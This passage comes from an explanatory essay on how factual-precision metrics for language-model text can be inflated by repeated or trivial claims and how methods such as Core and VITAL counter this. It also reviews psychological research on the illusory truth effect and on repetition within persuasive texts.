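First, an NLI model checks whether each claim follows from the passage it came from, usually a sentence. The model then checks every pair of claims for entailment in both directions, and Core gives each claim a weight. Finally, Core solves an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if Core keeps claim *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *wᵢ* be the claim's weight. Core chooses the values of *x* that

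**maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ**

under two constraints:

- **xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1** whenever claim *i* entails claim *j* or claim *j* entails claim *i*, so the two can't both stay.
- At least a share *p* of the kept claims must follow from the passages they came from.

In Text B, the eleven statements about water all entail one another, so Core can keep at most one. The same applies to the six profit claims in Text C. The constraint also handles "Eastmere Pool exists" better than clustering does. Core can't keep that claim alongside nearly any other claim in the leaflet, so with equal weights, the total is higher if Core drops it and keeps the rest.

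The second constraint limits unfaithful claims, because extractors sometimes produce claims that the text doesn't support. To express this for a solver, Jiang and colleagues assign *p* − 1 to each kept claim that follows from its passage and *p* to each one that doesn't, and require the sum to be zero or less. With *p* = 0.8, a faithful claim contributes −0.2 and an unfaithful one 0.8, so Core can keep one unfaithful claim for every four faithful ones. Setting *p* to 1 excludes all unfaithful claims. Allowing some claims labeled unfaithful is useful because the NLI model makes mistakes. For instance, it may label "Eastmere Pool makes a profit" as not entailed by "It makes a profit", because that sentence alone doesn't identify "it".

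### Why uniform weights can keep the wrong claim

The simplest choice is to give every claim a weight of 1, so that Core keeps as many claims as it can. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, from which an extractor produces four claims, each more specific than the last. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the calculation:

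| Claim | Probability given only trivial claims | Uniform weight | Informativeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins was a pilot | 0.05 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot | 0.001 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 | 0.0002 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.0001 | 1 | 9.2 |

Each claim entails every claim above it, so Core can keep only one of the four. With uniform weights, every choice gives a total of 1, so the solver may return "Collins was a pilot" instead of the full claim. With informativeness weights, the full claim has the highest total, so Core keeps it.

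The choice of weights can decide the score. Suppose the text had wrongly dated the mission to 1970. The first three claims would be true and the last false, for a raw precision of 75%. Uniform weights could give either 100% or 0%, depending on which of the tied claims Core kept. Informativeness weights would always give 0%, because Core would keep only the claim with the wrong year. This prevents a vague true claim from hiding a specific error, but one wrong detail also cancels credit for everything correct in the claim.

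The informativeness weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only trivial facts about the subject:

**w(c) = −log P(c | trivial claims)**

The table uses natural logarithms. A claim with a probability of 1 has a weight of 0, and the weight rises as the probability falls. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues wrote nine templates for trivial claims, including that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A language model could also generate the templates for a new subject area. To estimate the probability, the researchers fine-tuned an NLI model on data that records how likely one sentence makes another. The model estimates the claim's probability given each trivial claim separately, and Core uses the lowest resulting weight.

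Core subtracts a small amount, ε, from every claim's weight, because the solver can otherwise keep a claim with zero weight without lowering the total. The subtraction makes a worthless claim's weight slightly negative, so the solver drops it. Core also uses a second NLI model to identify claims that follow directly from a trivial template, and caps their weights at zero before subtracting ε. The formula in the paper's appendix reverses this cap, apparently by mistake, so the description in the text is the better guide for implementation.

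For Eastmere, a suitable template would be "The pool contains water". Core would then drop the water claim from all three leaflets, leaving nine claims in each, seven of them true. Each leaflet would score 78%, compared with a deduplicated precision of 80%.

Weights also determine whether Core keeps a compound claim or its parts. If a text says someone has "excellent communication and interpersonal skills", an extractor can list one claim about both skills and a separate claim about each. Uniform weights favour the separate claims because there are more of them. Informativeness weights favour the compound only if its probability is lower than the product of its parts' probabilities. Skills like these tend to go together, so the compound's probability is usually higher than that. If each skill has a probability of 0.3 and the combination 0.15, the separate claims have a total weight of 2.4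 and the compound 1.9.

Core keeps a compound claim instead of its parts when the parts cannot both be true. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text stating that a coin lands on both heads and tails. Keeping the two parts would give a score of 50%, since one of them must be right. The compound is impossible, so it has an enormous weight, and Core keeps it and gives a score of 0. This prevents a model from getting partial credit by listing every possible answer.

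### The weights do not enter the final score

After Core returns its list, the original checker verifies those claims and calculates factual precision as usual. The weights affect the score only by determining which claims Core keeps. A kept claim with a weight of 9.2 counts exactly as much as one with a weight of 0.5.

The code that Jiang and colleagues released works the same way, passing only the text of the selected claims back to the checker. Its default weights are uniform, so without further settings it removes copies but not trivial claims, and Text B scores 80% instead of 78%. The sample code for turning on informativeness weights also omits most of the commas between the nine trivial templates. Python joins adjacent strings that have no comma between them, so anyone who copies the sample gets two templates instead of nine, and one of the two contains eight sentences.

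Builders can also supply their own weights. In one variant, Jiang and colleagues keep a claim's weight if a language model classifies its source sentence as relevant and set the weight to 0 otherwise. This could remove filler such as the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes.

### What Core does to padded and ordinary texts

Jiang and colleagues ran Core on the ordinary and padded texts described earlier. Without it, both kinds of padding had raised Mistral's scores in every subject. With it, the scores were:

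| Subject and checker, with Core | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Biographies, finer claims | 48.3% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 79.7% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
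| Geography, FActScore | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Ordinary answers now rank first in every row. The gap is smallest, at less than 5 points, for trivial biographies under the finer extraction prompt.

Removing copies can't account for scores as low as these. A biography that states one true fact twenty times has a precision of 100% after deduplication, because the one remaining claim is true. Yet 78% of the claims in Mistral's repetitive biographies were supported before filtering, and the score afterwards was 21.9%. One possible explanation is that Core keeps the most surprising paraphrase. Of twenty sentences about an actress being Indian, it might keep the one about her descent, which the evidence may not support. Another is that Core drops every claim in some texts, which then score zero. The 0.7% score for GPT-2's trivial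 biographies fits that explanation well. The published results don't separate these effects, but in either case the adjusted score penalizes padding and doesn't estimate how much of the padded text is true.

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. The drop is 4.4 points for biographies under FActScore and 12.1 for medicine, but less than 2 for culture, geography and biographies under SAFE. An adjusted score is therefore not comparable with a published score from a checker run without Core.

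The mixing experiment tested whether padding could still make a summary with planted errors score higher than the clean original. Without Core, fewer than ten added sentences were enough. With Core, the flawed summaries' scores stayed fairly stable as the padding grew and never overtook those of the clean versions, whether the padding was trivial or repetitive. This is good evidence that Core stops the two tricks it was designed to stop, but the experiment didn't include any others.

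Neither experiment shows how often Core removes a claim that it should have kept. Jiang and colleagues tested Core's behaviour because reliable human judgements of factual precision are hard to obtain, so nobody labelled the claim pairs as duplicates or non-duplicates. When they swapped in different NLI models, the scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or higher, but they used only ordinary Mistral biographies, which had less repetition and so gave the models fewer chances to differ. A high correlation also wouldn't reveal an error that all three models share, such as merging claims that give different years.

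Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core may not stop every way of inflating a score. They also note that Core depends on the quality of each component, including the NLI model that finds entailments and the model that estimates informativeness. They expect better models to make it more accurate.

### Counting each fact once for recall

Someone building a checker may not need to filter the whole list of claims for duplicates. Text B gained most on recall, and measuring recall against a fixed list of facts prevents that gain.

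In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give a language model a list of claims and ask it to write a text that uses them and adds nothing else. The list must not contain duplicates or contradictions. Recall is the share of listed claims that the text expresses, so repeating a claim does not raise it.

Suppose the council's list contains 20 facts about Eastmere Pool, and Texts A and B both include the same 8. Both texts then have a recall of 0.40. The repeated water claim still raises precision, but F1 rises only from 0.53 to 0.55, whereas F1@20 rises to 0.90.

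This approach avoids comparing every pair of claims, and it also shows which facts the writer left out. But someone has to supply the list. In He and colleagues' tests, the list was part of the task and averaged 12 to 64 claims, depending on the type of text. A request for a biography doesn't include one. Without a list, a builder can get the same F1 for Text B by counting only distinct supported claims in VeriScore's recall term, but that still requires a way to detect duplicates.

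### Capping the number of claims

Another option is to limit how many claims the checker considers. Saeed and Razniewski ask a language model for up to 10 claims from each encyclopedia article, however long it is. This makes the cost per article predictable, which matters with more than a million articles to check. It also prevents writers from gaining by producing hundreds of supported claims.

A cap does less for precision. If a checker picked 10 of Text B's 20 claim instances at random, 9 would be supported on average, so the expected score would still be 90%. The result improves only if the extractor chooses distinct claims, which a model reading the whole article may do. A cap also leaves the rest of the text unchecked, so errors there don't affect the score.

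### Weighting claims by importance to the question

Repeated mentions of water would do little harm if the checker ignored claims that don't help answer the reader's question. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) designed a set of measures called VITAL around this idea. Given the question and the list of claims, a language model ranks the claims by importance and labels each one vital, okay or less important. It ignores whether the claims are true, so a wrong answer to the question still counts as vital.

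VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. VITAL recall is the share of vital facts from a separate list that the answer includes. The list is compiled from source documents and covers the facts a good answer should contain. Two further measures show, as a yes or no, whether the answer makes any unsupported vital claim and whether it leaves out any vital fact.

To test the measures, Wanner and colleagues collected 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece changed to something false. The last measure for each type of question in this table is the flag for unsupported vital claims:

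| Questions | Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Single-answer | VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Single-answer | VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Single-answer | Answers flagged | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Open-ended | VITAL precision | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
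| Open-ended | VITAL recall | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Open-ended | Answers flagged | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

For questions with a single answer, getting the key fact wrong lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. This difference nearly disappeared for open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is much less clear which facts matter most. The model labelled an average of 11 claims as vital in each open-ended answer, compared with 4 for single-answer questions.

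The flag caught almost 90% of the wrong single-answer responses, but it also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones, some of which may contain real errors. GPT-4o wrote the answers, altered them, and labelled and checked the claims, so its biases could affect every stage.

VITAL doesn't remove duplicate claims and wasn't designed to. Its prompt requires the model to label every claim once and keep the original number of claims. In one published example, the vital claims about a falsified answer include both "The duo penned the song" and "The duo penned the song specifically for Whitney Houston", although the second entails the first.

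How repetition affects VITAL precision depends on which claims the text repeats. Suppose the question is whether Eastmere should keep its pool open, and the model labels three claims as vital: the school lessons (true), the profit (false) and the distance to the nearest other pool (false). Text A's VITAL precision is 1/3, or 33%. Text B also scores 33%, because the statements about water aren't vital. Five extra mentions of the school lessons would raise the score to 6/8, or 75%, while the five extra profit claims in Text C lower it to 1/8, or 13%. The flag for an unsupported vital claim is set in every version, because one false vital claim is enough to set it and true ones can't clear it.

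Core and VITAL could be combined, with Core removing duplicate claims before a language model labels the rest. Wanner and colleagues treated Core as a separate filtering method and did not test the combination. They also considered weighting each claim by its rank but left open how to choose the weights, which may depend on what readers care about and the type of question.

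## What repeated exposure does to a reader's belief

A filter such as Core drops the second copy of a claim because it adds no information, but that copy may still affect the reader. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s. They show people some statements, wait, and then ask them to rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones.

### The first experiment

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave college students a list of 60 plausible statements on subjects they probably knew little about. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, quote a true one, "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and a false one, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". The students rated their confidence in each statement on a seven-point scale, then did the same for a second list two weeks later and a third two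 weeks after that. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other 40 on each list were new.

The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other statements stayed steady, so the students were not simply rating everything higher. The rise was similar for true and false statements. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, later researchers found the same effect with rumours, opinions, product claims and health information.

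Most later experiments have only two stages. Participants first see each statement once, often while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting it is. They then rate the truth of a second set of statements, usually half repeated and half new. Careful researchers also vary which statements each participant sees twice, so that a statement that is believable anyway is as likely to be new as repeated.

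### The average effect and the quality of the evidence

Researchers usually report the effect as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found a difference of 0.39 between ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. The difference between repeated and new statements in the final test was larger, and later papers give it as either 0.50 or 0.53.

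Ye and colleagues' newer estimate, 0.37, uses only the comparison with new statements and is noticeably lower than the older figure for that comparison. One reason is that they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, which can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished.

In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 on a six-point scale. With that spread, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point. The conversion is rough because the spread of ratings differs between studies.

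Henderson, Westwood and Simons considered a pooled estimate for the whole literature unjustified. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, they catalogued 181 studies from 93 articles and found that about half reported neither how much the key ratings varied nor enough information to calculate it. Ye and colleagues filled such gaps by estimating the standard deviation for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and a correlation for 282. Using the lowest or highest plausible values instead kept the result between 0.35 and 0.44. That is reassuring, but it doesn't help if the studies that left out these figures differ systematically from the others.

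The success rate is also suspiciously high. Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test of the effect, 96% found it. Henderson and colleagues point out that even if the effect is always real, the studies would have needed an average 96% chance of detecting it, and the average across psychology is probably below 50%. Only 15 of the 93 articles reported a preregistered study, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance. The preregistered experiments described below also found the effect, so publication bias is more likely to have exaggerated its size than to have created it.

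The studies also cover a narrow range of situations. Three-quarters used trivia, more than half tested students, and all the published ones came from 12 Western countries. In 85% of studies, participants saw each statement only once before the test. Only eight studies repeated a statement in different words, as the leaflets in Eastmere do. Ye and colleagues found 16 effect sizes for reworded statements, averaging 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repeats. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that rewording weakens the effect.

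### How belief grows with each exposure

Hassan and Barber tested how seeing a statement many times affects belief in it. In their first experiment, participants saw 50 trivia statements in random order, between one and nine times each, and rated how interesting they found the statement each time. A week later they rated the truth of those statements and 50 new ones, from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The second experiment used fewer statements but showed some up to 27 times.

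| Earlier exposures | Average truth rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average truth rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

The rating rose most when people encountered a statement for the second time, at the test. A single earlier exposure raised it by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. The next eight exposures together added 0.42 and 0.52, or roughly 0.05 to 0.07 each. The 18 after that added only 0.09 in total, which was not statistically significant.

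The samples were small because many people dropped out. About 150 agreed to take part in each experiment, and only a third of them reached the final analysis. All the statements were true, so the experiments can't show whether false ones follow the same curve.

Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, tested repeated exposure in daily life. They texted participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days and asked how interesting each one was. On day 16, 435 people rated the truth of ten key statements, five true and five false, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting this final survey. The scale ran from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), with 3 for "possibly false" and 4 for "possibly true".

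Each doubling of the number of views raised the rating by about 0.25 points, for true and false statements alike. The second view added about 0.25 points, the third and fourth about 0.13 each, and the ninth to sixteenth about 0.03 each. Going from one view to sixteen raised the rating by about one point. The paper describes the 0.25 as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, which would make the total 0.7, but its description of how the researchers coded the number of views implies a gain per doubling.

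Both research teams call the relationship logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of exposures raises belief by about the same amount. Their main tests compared a logarithmic curve only with a straight line, so the tests are good evidence that the gains shrink but weaker evidence that the curve is logarithmic. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, for example, a logarithmic curve through the ratings for 0 and 27 exposures predicts a rating of 3.90 after one exposure. The actual rating was 4.26, so the first exposure raised belief more than the curve predicts.

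In a 1991 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, participants rated the truth of the statements in each of six sessions, and their ratings showed no clear rise after the second exposure. Fazio and colleagues, whose own participants rated only interest until the final survey, suggest that judging truth repeatedly may have weakened the effect. Hassan and Barber favour the explanation that the later gains existed but were too small to detect from one session to the next.

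In the text-message experiment, it made no detectable difference to participants' ratings whether statements arrived on consecutive days just before the survey or at intervals over the two weeks. However, the consecutive messages were more recent, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing. Neither schedule resembles six mentions of a claim in one leaflet, where readers may notice the repetition and suspect an attempt to persuade them.

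### Why repetition makes a statement seem truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes in information. A statement is easier to process the second time. Because true statements are also often easy to process, people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes only from repetition.

Familiarity is a closely related explanation, in which people recognise that they have come across a statement before and treat that recognition as evidence that it is true. Fluency and familiarity usually rise together, so an experiment that varies only repetition can't separate their effects.

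A third account, referential theory, concerns the links between ideas in memory. Reading "The council replaced the pool's boiler in 2021" connects the council, the boiler and the year. Each repetition strengthens those connections, and people judge a statement true when its parts fit together. On this view, fluency may result from the stronger connections.

The accounts differ most clearly when there is no repetition. If ease of processing alone matters, a new statement should seem truer in a legible font or in speech that is easy to understand, and Hassan and Barber cite experiments that found both. Referential theory doesn't obviously explain why a font would matter. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect of repetition reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. That fits the idea that people have learned to use ease as a cue to truth.

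Referential theory predicts that reading a statement won't strengthen belief in another that contradicts it, even if the two share the same words. For example, reading that the pool makes a profit could make the claim that it makes no profit feel familiar, but the two statements connect the ideas differently. Udry and Barber, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, argue that repetition strengthens belief only if the meaning stays consistent. Paraphrases don't show which theory is right, because a repeated idea can be easier to process even in new words.

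Fazio and colleagues turned these ideas into a computer model to see whether they could produce shrinking gains. The model represents each statement as a list of 100 features and stores an incomplete copy, with about 60% of the features, every time a participant sees it. To judge a statement, it calculates the similarity *s* between the statement and each copy in memory, then cubes and adds the results:

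**familiarity = s₁³ + s₂³ + s₃³ + …**

**truth rating = T + M × (familiarity − baseline)**

*T* is an average rating, *M* sets how strongly familiarity affects it, and the baseline reflects how familiar the other statements in the test have been. A copy with 60% of the features has a similarity of about 0.6 and adds about 0.22 to the total. In this version every exposure adds the same amount, so the rating rises in a straight line, unlike the real ratings.

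The researchers then changed one assumption so that the model stores less of a statement as the statement becomes more familiar. A copy with 30% of the features adds about 0.03, an eighth as much as one with 60%. This version reproduced the curve and fitted the data much better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. People may pay less attention to something they have already read, but the researchers caution that another mechanism could produce the same curve. The model also uses one number for both familiarity and fluency, so it can't show which of them matters.

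The baseline implies that repetition should matter less when everything in a test is equally familiar. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 when one group rated repeated statements and another rated new ones, compared with 0.38 when each person rated both. The difference is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant, and the lower figure comes from just five effect sizes.

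### What weakens the effect and what doesn't

Knowing the right answer gives readers little protection against repetition. Hassan and Barber describe experiments in which repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted participants' knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. But only 15 of the 181 studies in the systematic map checked what participants knew, and in one set of supposedly unknown trivia, people could answer 36% of the questions correctly.

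Studies disagree on whether repetition makes absurd statements more believable. *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) argues from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition raises belief in all statements. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it had no reliable effect on belief in extremely implausible ones. An article in Big Think describes a UCLouvain experiment in which five repetitions made people give more credence to "The Earth is a perfect square". A higher rating for such a statement may only mean that people are slightly less certain it is false.

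Ye and colleagues also compared studies by what participants did and what they were told. The averages below don't adjust for other differences between the studies.

| Condition | Average effect | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants first rated truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| Participants first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| Participants first only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
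| General warning before first exposure | 0.34 | 163 |
| No warning before first exposure | 0.44 | 41 |
| General warning before the test | 0.38 | 66 |
| No warning before the test | 0.37 | 41 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| No cue about truth | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Test immediately after exposure | 0.46 | 135 |
| Test within a day | 0.33 | 138 |
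| Test after two days to a week | 0.36 | 47 |
| Test after more than a week | 0.25 | 41 |

Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it nearly removes the effect of repetition on belief. Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found the same for news headlines in two experiments, reported in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. Participants who first rated headlines for interest later judged them more accurate than new headlines, but those who first rated them for truthfulness did not.

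Hasher and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their students rated the statements' truth in every session and still gave repeated statements higher ratings. The delay between sessions may explain the difference. Hasher's sessions were two weeks apart, and Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection from an early truth judgement disappears after about two days.

A general warning that some statements are false made no clear difference, whether it came before the first exposure or before the test. Individual experiments have found that warnings help in particular circumstances. The comparison may miss this because many studies didn't report exactly what they told participants.

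Specific information about a statement works much better. When participants received a cue that a statement was false, repetition lowered its truth rating on average. The most effective cue was feedback at the end of the first stage, with an average effect of −1.12, followed by immediate feedback (−0.91) and information that the source was unreliable (−0.73). Simple "false" labels had an average effect of 0.04, so repeated statements with these labels seemed about as true as new ones. Each average comes from 2 to 16 effect sizes, and Ye and colleagues treat these results as exploratory.

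The effect lasts, though it may fade. One experiment still found it after three months. Ye and colleagues saw no consistent decline across delays, but the studies they compared also differed in other ways. Fazio and colleagues cite an experiment that varied the delay directly and found the largest effect when the second exposure came within minutes of the first, with smaller effects after days or weeks. Very few studies have tested anyone after more than a month.

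### Higher ratings and the ability to tell true from false

Repetition can raise truth ratings without making people worse at telling true statements from false ones. If it raises the ratings of both by the same amount, people become more willing to call things true, but they still rate true statements higher than false ones by the same margin.

Most of the evidence follows this pattern. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 199 moderators rated headlines about COVID-19, some of which they had seen earlier in the session. Repetition raised accuracy ratings by 0.10 points, while true headlines scored 0.66 points higher than false ones. The effect of repetition was similar for true and false headlines. When the researchers split the ratings at the middle of the scale, 48.5% of repeated headlines were rated true, compared with 45.3% of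 new ones.

*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports a similar result. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of true and false information by amounts that did not differ significantly. The increase was about a tenth as large as the difference in perceived accuracy between true and false information, so a single repetition has a modest effect compared with the other things people use to judge a statement.

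But this reasoning assumes that true and false statements are repeated equally often, and a text or a speaker can repeat only the false ones. The regression that Fazio and colleagues published for their text-message experiment makes it possible to calculate what would happen then:

| | Seen once | Seen 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 4.31 | 5.30 |
| False statement | 3.37 | 4.38 |

With equal exposure, true statements score more than 0.9 points higher than false ones in both columns. But a false statement seen 16 times scores 4.38, slightly higher than the 4.31 for a true statement seen once. Repetition raises the false statement's score past the middle of the scale, from nearer "possibly false" to a little above "possibly true". If the 0.25 is the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, the true statement seen once still scores higher, but only by about a quarter of a point.

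The exact figures depend on ten trivia statements that participants probably knew little about. The calculation still shows that when a false statement has had much more exposure than a true one, repetition can mislead people about which is true. Text C has this imbalance, since it mentions the false profit claim six times and everything else once.

### False headlines and political claims

In 2018 Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect with real false headlines from the 2016 US presidential election. Hassan and Barber report that people found the headlines more believable after seeing them before, even when the headlines went against their politics. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* notes that the increase also appeared when the headlines carried warning labels. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the average of 0.04 for false labels, because that figure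 comes from five effect sizes and has a wide margin of error. The wording of the label may also matter. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that labeling a headline as disputed by fact-checkers does little to reduce the effect, while labeling it false can eliminate the effect.

The effect is generally smaller for headlines than for trivia, averaging 0.17 for headlines and 0.41 for trivia. Trivia experiments use statements chosen because people can't easily judge them, whereas many headlines contain clues that readers can use, such as a political slant or an unlikely story.

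The effect on headlines extends to daily life. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, sent 607 people text messages with headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants found the repeated headlines truer than new ones and judged the wrongdoing in them less severely.

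A higher accuracy rating may not change what people intend to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, participants who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated their accuracy at 2.56 on average, compared with 2.18 for those who had seen them once. Ratings of false pro-vaccine headlines did not increase significantly. The additional exposures had no corresponding effect on participants' intentions to get vaccinated.

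In *All the President's Lies*, Pillai, Kim and Fazio (2023) looked for the effect of repetition on belief outside experiments, using claims that Donald Trump repeated during his first presidency. The *Washington Post* counted an estimated 30,573 false claims, some of which he made hundreds of times. According to a Vanderbilt University press release, *New study reveals correlation between Trump's repeated falsehoods and public misperceptions* (2023), the researchers asked 754 Americans to rate the truth of 150 of his claims without telling them who had made them.

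The more often Trump had repeated a false claim, the more Republicans believed it and the less Democrats did. The link between repetition and belief was stronger among people who watched more right-leaning cable news, and for claims that Trump had repeated mostly on Twitter. The researchers suggest that Republicans' news sources may have amplified the claims while Democrats' sources ignored or rejected them. This would fit the experiments in which telling people that a statement is false reverses the effect of repetition.

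The survey can't show that repetition caused the beliefs, because Trump, rather than the researchers, chose which claims to repeat. He may have repeated claims more often because his supporters already believed them. The claims he repeated most may also have been more plausible to Republicans, or more prominent in the news for other reasons. The researchers knew how often Trump had made each claim, but not how often each respondent had heard it or whether a correction came with it. Because the trends in the two parties were opposite, the number of repetitions alone doesn't predict whether belief will rise or fall.

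## What repetition within a single text does

Donald Trump's claims reached people over several years, through speeches, television and Twitter. A resident of Eastmere who reads Text C sees the false profit claim six times in a minute or two, from an author who clearly wants to save the pool. The standard experiment on the illusory truth effect differs from both, because it uses unrelated factual statements and nobody seems to be arguing for anything.

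Few researchers have repeated a claim within one short document and then asked readers whether it is true. The closest experiments repeat a poster, a whole message or an opinion.

### Seeing a campaign claim six times in a few minutes

In *Effects of Message Repetition and Negativity on Credibility Judgments and Political Attitudes*, Ernst, Kühne and Wirth (2017) showed 205 people pictures of Swiss campaign posters in an online experiment. Participants thought they were judging how well each street location suited a poster. One poster, for the Liberal Party, appeared one, three or six times, mixed with five filler posters. It always included the same factual claim: "In Switzerland, 90 genetically engineered drugs help against 153 known diseases". Some participants saw the claim with a neutral slogan in favour of research, and others saw it with a slogan attacking the Green Party and a picture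 of a woman in a wheelchair hiding her face.

Participants then rated the claim's credibility from 1 to 7:

| Slogan | Seen once | Seen 3 times | Seen 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.53 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Negative | 3.93 | 4.50 | 3.85 |

With either slogan, ratings were higher after three viewings than after one. Between three and six viewings, the rating rose slightly with the neutral slogan, though not statistically significantly, and fell by 0.65 points with the negative one. A checker would treat the two posters alike because they have the same claim, verdict and number of instances.

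The fall is the more surprising but less certain result. It was significant in the researchers' regression, but no two of the negative poster's three ratings differed significantly in pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple tests. Each group had only 27 to 39 people.

The design came from Koch and Zerback's earlier experiment with campaign slogans, reported in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit* ("Repetition and Truth", 2011). According to Ernst and colleagues, credibility in that experiment rose up to three repetitions and fell at six. Koch and Zerback wrote only that their data hinted at such a curve. They also found that repetition raised credibility only among people who already knew something about the topic, which is odd, because trivia experiments find the effect with facts people know little about.

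### When readers notice an attempt to persuade

Ernst and colleagues explain the fall with an idea they credit to a later paper by Koch and Zerback (2013). Repetition makes a claim familiar, which raises its credibility. But it also makes an attempt to persuade easier to recognise, and people who recognise one find the communicator, the message or both less credible. Negative messages attract more attention, so people should recognise the attempt sooner in those messages.

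A simple formula shows how these two effects could produce a rise and then a fall:

**change in credibility after k mentions = F(k) − N(k) × D**

Here *F*(*k*) is the gain from familiarity, *N*(*k*) is the share of readers who have recognised the attempt to persuade by the *k*th mention, and *D* is how many points recognition takes off their ratings on average. Suppose that each doubling of the mentions adds 0.25 points through familiarity, as in the text-message experiment, and that *D* is 1 point. Going from three mentions to six then lowers average credibility if more than another 25% of readers recognise the attempt by the sixth.

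The poster experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Ernst and colleagues asked participants about credibility, negativity and their attitude to gene technology, but not whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade. The purpose of a campaign poster is also obvious, so it is unclear what people would recognise at the sixth viewing that they had missed at the first. Participants may just have grown tired of an unpleasant poster.

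Cacioppo and Petty (1979) came closer to a test by asking people what they were thinking. In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, participants heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in a row and rated how far they agreed with it. In both experiments, agreement rose and then fell with more repetitions, whichever position the message supported. In the second experiment, participants also listed their thoughts. Counterarguments decreased and then increased with repetition, while thoughts unrelated to the topic kept increasing.

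The number of arguments participants could recall was unrelated to how much they agreed, so better memory of the message alone does not explain the early rise in agreement. Cacioppo and Petty attributed the rise to the chance to think the arguments through. This differs from the familiarity explanation, in which a claim gains credibility without any extra thought. The later growth in counterarguments fits the idea that too much repetition provokes resistance, though boredom could also have played a part.

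Cacioppo and Petty repeated the whole message, whereas Text C repeats some claims more than others. Hearing Text A five times would expose a listener to 50 claim instances, 40 of them supported, so raw precision would stay at 80%. Every claim would also gain the same number of exposures.

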